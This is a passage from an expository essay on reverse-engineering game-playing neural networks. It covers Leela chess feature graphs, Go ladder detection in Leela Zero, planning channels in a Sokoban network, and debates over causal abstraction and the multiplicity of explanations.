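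We also can't infer from these figures how well BT4 would play with all the replacements installed, because small errors could accumulate over 15 layers. The Othello thesis measured the effect on the output directly. Its original model made legal moves 99.62% of the time, compared with 99.3% to 99.6% with sparse replacements, but the replacements had been trained to preserve exactly this output. Even if the outputs match closely, a replacement might work differently from the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates this concern with different sorting algorithms that give the same result.

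Pruning removes much more. A position has 57,600 active features (30 on each of 64 squares in each of 30 parts), counting a feature once for every square where it is active. The graph for the mate keeps 200 of them, about one in 290. Many of the others may have no effect on this move, but the selection method can also miss important features. It removes features one at a time, so a feature will seem unimportant if others can compensate for its loss. Lin and colleagues report that this happens with the bishop features.

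A list of the strongest single effects need not be a working mechanism. *FlyHack* (2026) ranked the 604 connections in a model of a fly's visual system by the effect of removing each one, then kept only the highest-ranked and set the rest to zero. It typically took 320 connections to reproduce the model's behaviour on at least six of eight test clips. The same may not be true of Leela.

A completeness test for the mate on h7 would keep the 200 features, replace everything else and check whether the three main moves still get about the same probabilities as before. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes such tests on language models trained with most connections kept at zero, which makes small circuits easier to find. The interventions on BT4 change only a few named features at a time, so they provide evidence for several parts of the decision but do not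 show that the graph contains most of it.

The choice of examples also matters. Lin and colleagues concentrate on moves with a probability above 25% because the effects are clearer. Their other cases include the knight sacrifice on g6 from the look-ahead experiments, whose graph includes features for a rook attack on h4.

In another case, BT4 finds a knight sacrifice on e5 that Lin and colleagues say even strong players, such as their annotator rated above 2100, might miss. The researchers read several reasons for the move from the graph, such as opening a file for a rook and preparing a queen attack on f7. A strong commentator would give the same reasons, but without interventions like those on h7, they remain an interpretation of feature names.

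### Comparing better and worse lines

The graph also doesn't cover search. The full player would probably reach the mate on h7 within its first few visits, since the policy network gives it 28.8%, and the result after that move is certain. Explaining a more complex move would require including what the program found in the later positions.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to include these positions. He sampled a better and a worse line from a starting position. He then trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations for the starting position joined to those for a later position in one of the lines. Unlike a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input.

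Poupart divided the features into two groups, c for what the two lines have in common and d for what distinguishes them. Besides the usual terms for accuracy and sparsity, training reduced this quantity:

Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ |d⁺ · d⁻|

The plus and minus signs refer to the two lines. The first sum is zero when the common features have the same activations in both lines. The second is zero when no distinguishing feature is active in both. If a better line opens a file and a worse one doesn't, a feature for the open file should therefore appear in d.

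The results were weak. The features accounted for 81% of the variation in the activations, but a probe that used the d features to tell better lines from worse ones had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 0.566. The c features, which were not supposed to contain this information, scored 0.537. Poupart writes that the c features did better, but his table shows the opposite. Some features responded mainly to one square, such as a1, or to one particular line, so they represented specific examples rather than a general idea.

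Poupart also generated the lines without a full tree search, choosing moves with a formula that combines the network's outputs but ignores visit counts. A "better" line is therefore better only according to the network's quick evaluation. In test matches, the best version of the formula did slightly worse on average than the policy network alone.

He presents one feature that seems to mark safe squares and another that seems to mark rook threats, and says he picked these examples by hand. He did not test whether changing a feature would change the program's move, so even the convincing ones could describe the positions without affecting the program's planning.

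## Has any skill been reverse engineered across many positions?

Even a complete graph of the mate on h7 would explain only one move in one position. To explain a skill, researchers have to find a mechanism that works the same way in positions they have never examined. One project tried this for the ladder, a basic Go tactic, and another for how a small network solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The Go network belongs to a superhuman program, but the Sokoban account explains much more.

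### Ladders in Go

A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones by leaving it with only one empty point next to it. The defender adds a stone on that point, which gives the group two empty points again. The attacker fills one of these, renewing the threat. Because the attacker blocks from alternate sides, the chain of stones runs diagonally across the board like a staircase. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole chain.

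The defender escapes if one of their own stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the ladder's path. When the chain reaches the breaker, the defender in effect gains a turn. Continuing a ladder is therefore a good move for the attacker if there is no breaker, but usually a bad one if there is, even if the breaker is far away.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero judges ladders. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero. It is not the chess program Leela. Du chose it over the stronger KataGo because KataGo receives ladder results in its input, while Leela Zero has to work them out from the stones. Its largest network has 40 layers and 47 million parameters, and Du examined it without search.

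Each layer outputs 256 channels, each of which is a map of the board with one number per point. Many channels keep the same recognisable meaning from layer to layer. Some record where each player's stones are, and channel 166 shows which moves look best. Du found channel 166 by reading the weights in the final part of the network, without training a probe.

Passing doesn't belong to any point on the board, so the network has to store its estimate of a pass somewhere else. It mostly uses the top edge, and the third row from the bottom contributes a little. Go has no top or bottom, so rotating a position should not affect whether to pass. But Du predicted from the weights that a position with its best moves on the third row from the bottom would get a higher probability of passing than the same position rotated. The probability was two to three times as high.

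### What channel 118 records

To study ladders, Du generated 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker. The network gave the attacker's ladder move an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one, and measured how much of the difference this reproduced:

effect = (ln p(patched) − ln p(no breaker)) / (ln p(breaker) − ln p(no breaker))

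Copying channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall from 39.7% to about 5.6%. This changes only 1,805 numbers, one for each of the 361 points in each of the five layers. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, so in Du's example the breaker could not have affected the ladder move much earlier.

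The effect is remarkably concentrated for a network of this size. It is less clear what the channel represents. When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 hardly changed. Du therefore calls it a breaker indicator rather than a ladder detector, yet also writes that the channel stores the network's assessment of the ladder. The first description fits the evidence better. The channel may simply mark an enemy stone further along the diagonal, and later layers may combine this with signs of a ladder.

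Nobody has traced how the later layers do this. When Du copied each channel in every layer, 152 of the 256 had an effect of at least 1%, and Du judged it impractical to map all the important parts. Even the origin of channel 118 is only partly explained. Of the 1,024 channels in the first four layers (256 in each), Du identified 154 that help form it, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the difference between the boards.

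Du also wanted to know whether the network plays out ladders internally. Plots of a few channels seemed to show that it does, but those channels had no causal role in the choice of the ladder move. The plots alone would have suggested a convincing mechanism that the network doesn't use. Du concludes that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics, because the judgement is complete by layer 4. That doesn't follow if channel 118 records only the breaker, since the judgement could still form in a later layer.

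The findings also cover only part of the skill. Channel 118 is an indicator for ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left, and each of the other three directions seems to have a similar one. All the test ladders had one of two starting lengths, because the network is much less accurate on shorter and longer ones.

### Sokoban and the value of extra thinking

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every target has a box on it. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

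In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network with about 1.29 million parameters, following a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and every channel is a map of the grid. It is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one step to the next. Before each move, it runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick. It learned by trial and error, from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels. It uses no tree search, and the researchers gave it no program for predicting what a move will do.

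The trained network is capable but not superhuman. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. A version adapted to larger boards solved most levels in a collection made for children but none in several harder collections.

Guez and colleagues had found that such networks solve more levels if they run for extra steps before the first move. During these thinking steps, the network keeps receiving the same position and its moves have no effect. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%. The extra steps helped most in levels where an obvious first push blocks the rest of the solution. In levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it ran without them.

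The network also produces such delays by itself. Early in a level, the agent (the figure that the network moves) often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move carries a small penalty. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these detours. When the researchers replaced a detour with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same route as it had after the detour for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of the levels. Most detours therefore seem to give the network time to compute.

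### Reading the plan with probes

If the network uses that time to plan, the plan should be somewhere in its activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in a network of the same design that they trained themselves. They trained one probe to predict, for every square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". The probes predicted far better from the network's activations than from its input.

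The predictions form paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid. The paths appear to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaces a route that cannot work.

To check that these arrows affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. Making these changes in the last layer caused the agent to walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

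In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had less success on difficult levels. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead, but changing the predicted direction of a push had the intended effect in only 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. They found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once or compares them, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search.

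### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network and examined its channels and weights directly. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store the plan. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Other channels represent the agent's moves in the same way or combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes for the same square due at different times.

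The plan grows through kernels, which are small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from its own value and those of its neighbours. The same kernel works on every square of the grid. The researchers describe the process as follows:

1. Kernels that read the board place positive values near the boxes and targets. These mark possible first and last pushes.
2. Other kernels extend the plan square by square. A push to the right raises the "right" value of the next square along, because the box will arrive there. Starting from a target, the kernels work backwards to the push that must come before. Weaker kernels link different directions, so a plan turns a corner mainly when it cannot continue straight on.
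3. Walls produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path, which cancels the pushes that led to the dead end.
4. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions lower one another's values, so the strongest push suppresses its rivals.
5. The network copies the box's path into the agent's channels and adds the agent's route to the box. Four further channels pick out the next step, and another four pass it to the part of the network that chooses the move.

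A small invented example shows how steps 1 to 4 work together. A box on square 1 has to reach square 6, and the agent can always get behind it:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (box) | 2 | wall |
| 3 | wall | wall |
| 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |

Pushing the box right once gets it stuck on square 2. The solution is to push it down twice and then right twice. Suppose that in each round, a push gains half the value of the push before it on its path and half the value of the push after it. Suppose also that the wall next to square 2 always has the value −3.

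| Push | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from square 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right from square 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Down from square 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Down from square 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Right from square 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Right from square 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

After round 1, the path down from the box has met the path back from the target, but the two pushes from square 1 are still tied. In round 2, the negative value reaches square 1 and breaks the tie. If each direction then subtracts the other's value, "right" falls to 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75 and "down" is left with 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, so the agent pushes the box down. The real network spreads these values over many channels and gives turns less weight than straight lines.

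In a level with two equally good routes, the 2025 study found that the channels held both at once until the one represented slightly more strongly suppressed the other. The earlier search for a separate score for each plan may have failed because the values that store a plan also determine which plan wins.

### Testing the Sokoban account

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the 59 path channels hold the long-term plan. At every step, they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current position. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

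They then tried to make the agent take a different move at 10,000 points in play by changing particular channels. For comparison, they listed the probes from 2024:

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next step | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next step | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
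| Activations, using the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because those channels sit just before the output. The box channels score only slightly higher than the box probe, and the margins of error overlap. The advantage over the agent probe is much larger. The researchers say the agent channels score modestly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

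Other interventions tested individual steps. When the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Over 512 levels, this change stopped a failing plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. When the researchers removed the kernels that link the "down" and "right" channels, two rival plans both stayed active.

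The most informative experiment tested why the network usually takes the shorter of two routes. According to the 2025 account, the values don't measure length, and short plans win because they connect to the target first. The researchers started the network with two partly finished plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which had the higher value when it connected. When the longer plan had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The obvious explanation, that the network has learned to avoid the penalty for each move, would have predicted its ordinary behaviour well but not its choice of the longer route.

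Knowing the mechanism also helped repair a failure. On boards much larger than those used in training, the values fade after 10 to 15 squares and the plan never connects. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 let the network solve one level on a 40-by-40 board and raised the largest solvable size of a zigzag level from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. The final part of the network accepts only one board size, so a simple probe had to replace it on these larger boards. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows a plan looping at that setting.

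Four more networks, trained from different random starting numbers, developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels. Most of them also showed clear competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore not specific to one training run, although all five networks share the same design.

### How both accounts fare on the five tests

| Test | Ladders in Leela Zero | Planning in the Sokoban network |
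|---|---|---|
| Fits known behaviour | Yes, for simple ladders | Yes, in most cases |
| Predicts new behaviour | For passing, not for ladders | Yes, including the choice of a longer route |
| Interventions work as expected | Yes, for one channel per direction | Yes, for most of the named steps |
| Covers most of the computation | No | Partly |
| A written program can replace the network | Not tested | Not tested |

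The fourth test is the hardest to score for Sokoban. The channels that store the plan clearly carry most of the long-term information, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not run the network with only the parts they describe intact and everything else replaced. They could not give a clear meaning to 21 of the 96 channels. Their predictions of the channels' activations, based on the board and the moves that followed, had a correlation with the real activations of 66.4% for box channels and 50.8% for agent channels. They regard these figures as lower limits, since a channel may also hold plans that the network later rejects. They also left a second kind of memory out of most of the analysis, although fixing it at its average value at the start of each step lowers performance by 21%.

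The agent sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

The worked example is the start of a program for the fifth test. A full version would need the real weights of the extension and competition kernels, plus rules for switching between boxes. Researchers could then compare its moves with the network's over thousands of levels. Until someone does this, the paper's own description, "partially reverse-engineered", seems right.

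### Why Sokoban was easier

Size is part of the reason. Leela Zero's network has about 36 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, and the Leela chess network in the look-ahead experiments has about 85 times as many. The Sokoban network also reuses the same three layers at every tick, so one kernel explains how a plan grows throughout a level. In Leela Zero, each of the 40 layers has its own weights, so an explanation of one layer doesn't apply to the next.

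The Sokoban network's channels also match the grid, and many have a clear meaning on their own. This is partly true of Leela Zero, and that is how Du could find channel 118. It is less true of the newer Leela chess networks, where attention links distant squares and individual neurons are hard to interpret.

The task probably matters most, because finding a path for a box has well-known solutions, including working from both ends at once. Bush and colleagues could therefore recognise the method from the arrows before anyone had read the weights. Researchers have no comparably short method to look for when a program chooses a strong move in chess or Go. The strongest programs also add a tree search to the network, whereas the Sokoban network plays on its own.

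## Can different explanations fit the same network equally well?

The explanation of the Sokoban network passed most of its tests, but a different explanation might have passed them too. To show that a network follows one particular algorithm, researchers need evidence that doesn't fit other algorithms that would give the same answers.

A network might take three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and output their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. An algorithm can compute parity with "exclusive or" (xor), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could compute a xor b first and then xor the result with c, or compute b xor c first and then xor the result with a.

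| a, b, c | a xor b | b xor c | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both algorithms give the right parity for all eight inputs, so nobody can tell from the network's answers which one it uses. Their intermediate steps differ for four of the inputs, but only an experiment inside the network can use that difference to tell them apart.

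### Swapping intermediate steps

Suppose one neuron seems to hold a xor b. Researchers can test this by running the network on 1, 0, 0, recording the neuron's value and inserting it into a run on 0, 0, 0. If the neuron holds a xor b, the recorded value is 1, and the network combines it with c = 0 to output 1 instead of 0. If the neuron holds b xor c, the recorded value is 0 and the output stays at 0.

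*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses interchange interventions, a form of patching with a precisely predicted result, to test for causal abstraction. Causal abstraction is a formal match between the steps of a simple algorithm and parts of a network, in which changing a step always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part. In the paper's example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two before the third. If researchers run it on 1, 2, 3 but insert the activations for the first sum from a run on 4, 5, 6, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

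The usual score for such a match is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it for one step of an algorithm as

IIA = (1 / n²) Σ [A(b, s) = N(b, s)]

- n is the number of possible inputs, and the sum runs over every pair of a base input b and a source input s.
- A(b, s) is the algorithm's output for b when the step takes the value it has for s.
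- N(b, s) is the network's output for b when the matching activations take the values they have for s.
- The square brackets count as 1 if the two outputs are equal and as 0 if they are not.

The parity network has 8 possible inputs and therefore 64 pairs. If the neuron holds a xor b and later layers combine it with c, the first algorithm scores 1. If the neuron holds b xor c and later layers combine it with a, the first algorithm predicts the output correctly for 32 pairs and scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

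Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap worked as predicted. They studied two language networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, which got 88% of a hard test right, matched the steps of a logical algorithm on a significant number of examples, while a simpler network that got 46% right matched them on far fewer. A probe could read one of these steps at nearly every location they tried in BERT, but swaps worked at only a few, which shows that interchange interventions are much more selective than probes.

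### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether more than one explanation of the same network could score perfectly. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation, and tried two strategies. "Where-then-what" starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, and then interprets the circuit's neurons. "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm and searches the network for activations that match the algorithm's steps.

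Their main example is a network that computes the xor of two inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each. With the where-then-what strategy, they removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed xor perfectly. They then assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such assignments on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

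They tried only two algorithms for xor with the what-then-where strategy. Both matched the network with an IIA of 1, and there were 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' steps and groups of neurons. They also tried all 56 formulas for xor up to a certain length on a separate network of the same size, and four matched perfectly.

The figure of 45,500 probably overstates the disagreement. In one circuit from the separate network, two of the interpretations differ only in whether a neuron computes "or" or copies its first input. The two gates give different results only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. Under both interpretations, that never happens, because the first input is 0 only when both of the network's inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only when both of the network's inputs are 0. An intervention could force this combination and might distinguish the two interpretations.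 But the 159 matches had already passed every interchange intervention, so better experiments of the same kind would not have reduced their number.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

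It is hard to say what this means for a chess network, which is much larger but also has far more to compute. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

Later results from language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits can do the same job in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, the choice of circuit may matter little, because they all describe one mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

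### How the map can do the network's work

In larger networks, a step of an algorithm seldom corresponds to particular neurons. Researchers therefore use an invertible map, which loses no information, to rewrite a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap one of these numbers, then invert the map to turn the list back into activations. They usually train the map to make the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as high as possible.

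The trouble is that the map can compute things the network has not. Suppose that a layer of the parity network only holds copies of a, b and c, and that the map replaces (a, b, c) with (a xor b, b, c). The map is invertible, because xor-ing the first two new numbers gives a again. With 0, 1, 1 as the base and 0, 0, 0 as the source, the test of the first algorithm goes like this:

1. The map turns the base into (1, 1, 1) and the source into (0, 0, 0).
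2. The researchers replace the first number of the base with that of the source, which gives (0, 1, 1).
3. The reverse map computes a as 0 xor 1, so the layer now holds a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1.
4. The later layers compute the parity of these, which is 1.

The first algorithm predicts the same output, because a xor b is 0 in the source and c is 1 in the base. The prediction also holds for the other 63 pairs, so the IIA is 1. But the map, not the layer, computed a xor b, and on the way back it set a to 1 even though a was 0 in both inputs.

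Another map, which replaces (a, b, c) with (a, b xor c, c), gives the second algorithm a perfect score on the same layer. The swap no longer distinguishes the two algorithms, as it did when they had to match a particular neuron.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the map can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task has a perfect match with every network that meets these conditions:

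- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Since no two inputs have the same activations, the activations identify the input, and the map stores that identity in each of its new numbers. After a swap, the swapped number identifies the source input and the others identify the base input, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. The reverse map then produces activations that make the later layers give that answer. The proof requires only that the network keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

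A chess network could plausibly meet these conditions. Chess has finitely many positions, and if we define the task as choosing the move the network chooses, the network solves it by definition. But the theorem applies only to algorithms that choose the same move as the network in every position, so an explanation that predicts the wrong moves is still wrong. Nobody has such an algorithm that a person could understand.

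### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps, including on networks that could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover such networks, so the results on them are separate evidence.

In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complex enough map, the IIA was 100% even for models with random parameters. These models had learned nothing, so the perfect score must have come mostly from the map.

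In a simpler task, a small network has to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. In this task, the most complex map scored over 80% on a random network.

The maps worked on new test sentences, but the IIA was low when those sentences used names absent from the map's training. In the task with pairs, one algorithm's IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map, including on trained networks, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it.

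### Would simpler maps solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which compute each new number as a weighted sum of the activations. No weighted sum of a, b and c equals a xor b, so a linear map could not have computed the missing step in the parity example. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on fully trained models, and their scores roughly tracked the models' performance.

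But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too can do part of the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the step that researchers are looking for. In one case, a map made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

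Linear maps can also miss information that a network contains. Some networks store information non-linearly, and linear probes could not read Othello-GPT's board until someone relabelled the discs.

A more flexible approach is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The largest model in the name task began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every stage, even before training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. We therefore learn more from the simpler maps about what training added. Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled rule for how much accuracy should justify how much complexity, and that researchers never settled the same dispute about probes. Still, training the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights is an easy check. If the score is just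 as high there, the original score isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

### Do more tests narrow the choice?

Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough to identify the right explanation, as a simple example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. Two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so there are two smallest circuits. But if the input is 1 and researchers set A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A predicts 0. The right explanation is the larger circuit containing both components, because only it predicts the results of all such interventions.

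Lin and colleagues believe that several features in Leela carry the same information about a bishop. A graph that kept only one of them might reproduce the move but would wrongly predict the effect of removing that feature.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two further requirements for circuits in language models. A circuit should be consistent across inputs for the same task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of large components were consistent but looked much the same for every task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also changed from one input to the next. The requirements are a useful filter because neither kind of circuit met both, but this result also suggests that researchers don't yet know what size of component to look for.

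Méloux and colleagues likewise recommend testing an explanation against several criteria, and they add that the match between explanation and network should cover the whole network, including the parts the explanation leaves out. They are not sure that this would always leave only one explanation. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

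### Is it enough to predict and control?

Someone who only wants to use a network might not care how many explanations fit, as long as one of them predicts its behaviour and shows how to change it. Méloux and colleagues accept this view as reasonable for people who state their practical goal. It is less satisfying for reverse engineering, which aims to find out what the network computes. Two explanations that are equally useful today may also give different predictions for a position that nobody has tried.

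Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction as a philosophical account of what it means for a system to carry out a computation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, possibly after a map re-describes the network's activations. They leave open which maps to allow.

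Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and see it as a new version of an old objection. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that even a very complicated map gives real control in principle, because it specifies which change to the network will have the effect the algorithm predicts. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation.

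They argue that a good explanation also lets us predict what will happen in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If our explanation is that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, we should expect the child to manage with arrows too. A map fitted to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this unless it identifies the parts that the child would also use for arrows. They cite a study in which steps located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task.

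This is a sensible standard, and the map that failed on new names would not meet it. But adopting it means accepting that causal abstraction alone cannot capture what most people mean when they say that a network "really" works in a certain way. Geiger, Harding and Icard also understate the practical danger. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the required maps, but this was true of only one algorithm in the task with pairs. For the other two, the complex maps scored almost perfectly on the trained network.

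### Which claims about game networks are at risk?

Nobody has counted the rival explanations for a strong chess or Go network. We can still compare how much researchers could adjust an explanation to match the network, because the more they could adjust, the weaker a good match is as evidence that the explanation is right.

Claims that depend on a flexible trained model are the most open to doubt, because that model may compute part of the result credited to the network. The complex probes first used to edit Othello-GPT's internal board could have done this, but it is much less likely with the later edits, which only added a list of numbers. The probe that predicts Leela's third move may also have this problem.

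Feature graphs have another source of variation, which is the choice of features to keep. Lin and colleagues had to make this choice in their graph for the queen's mate on h7, and another selection rule might have kept a different set. The network's output was also split between three moves, and in language models, alternative groups of neurons are most common when the output is split in this way. The individual interventions on named features are more reliable than the overall explanation built from them.

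Jenner and colleagues cut one attention connection in Leela without fitting a map between the network and an algorithm, so their finding that the connection affects the move holds whatever algorithm the network uses. But "look-ahead" is a claim about the algorithm, and the network might instead only mark h4 as a dangerous square for Black. Researchers could test this by patching in the activations of h4 from a position where a different piece gives mate there. The probability of the knight sacrifice should fall if the network represents the rook's move in particular, and should hardly change if it represents only danger. Du ran a test of this kind on the ladder channel in Leela Zero, and the result suggested that the channel marks the ladder breaker rather than whether the ladder works.

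The Sokoban explanation is the least exposed to this problem. Taufeeque and colleagues read most of it from individual channels and weights, without a trained map. They also ruled out a rival explanation, that the network chooses short routes to avoid the penalty for each move. But in Sokoban, researchers can test only the rival explanations they have thought of, whereas Méloux and colleagues could check every formula up to a certain length.

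## Can people understand and learn what only the program knows?

Even if researchers found the one correct explanation of a chess program, people might not be able to use it. An endgame table is a clear example. It lists every position with a certain set of pieces, such as king and pawn against king, along with the best move. A program that plays from the table looks up the position and makes the listed move, so it never makes a mistake and nothing about how it chooses is hidden.

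In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino quote the AI researcher Donald Michie's account of what happened when experts played against such a table. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs had computed one with about 4 million entries for king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from nearly every position, and chess masters could normally do so against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried many times to win against the table's defence and failed.

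Berliner and Day then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, because his program's table contained only positions and moves. Berliner and Day could have looked up the program's move in any position, but they would not have known why it was best, because the reason lies in all the positions that could follow it.

### The human window

Michie compared the table with a program at the opposite extreme, which stores only the rules of chess and works out every line of play to the end. Anyone can understand that program, but nobody can do its calculations in their head. People could look up positions in a printed version of the table, like numbers in a telephone directory, but the moves would make no sense to them. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs between these extremes that people can both understand and carry out.

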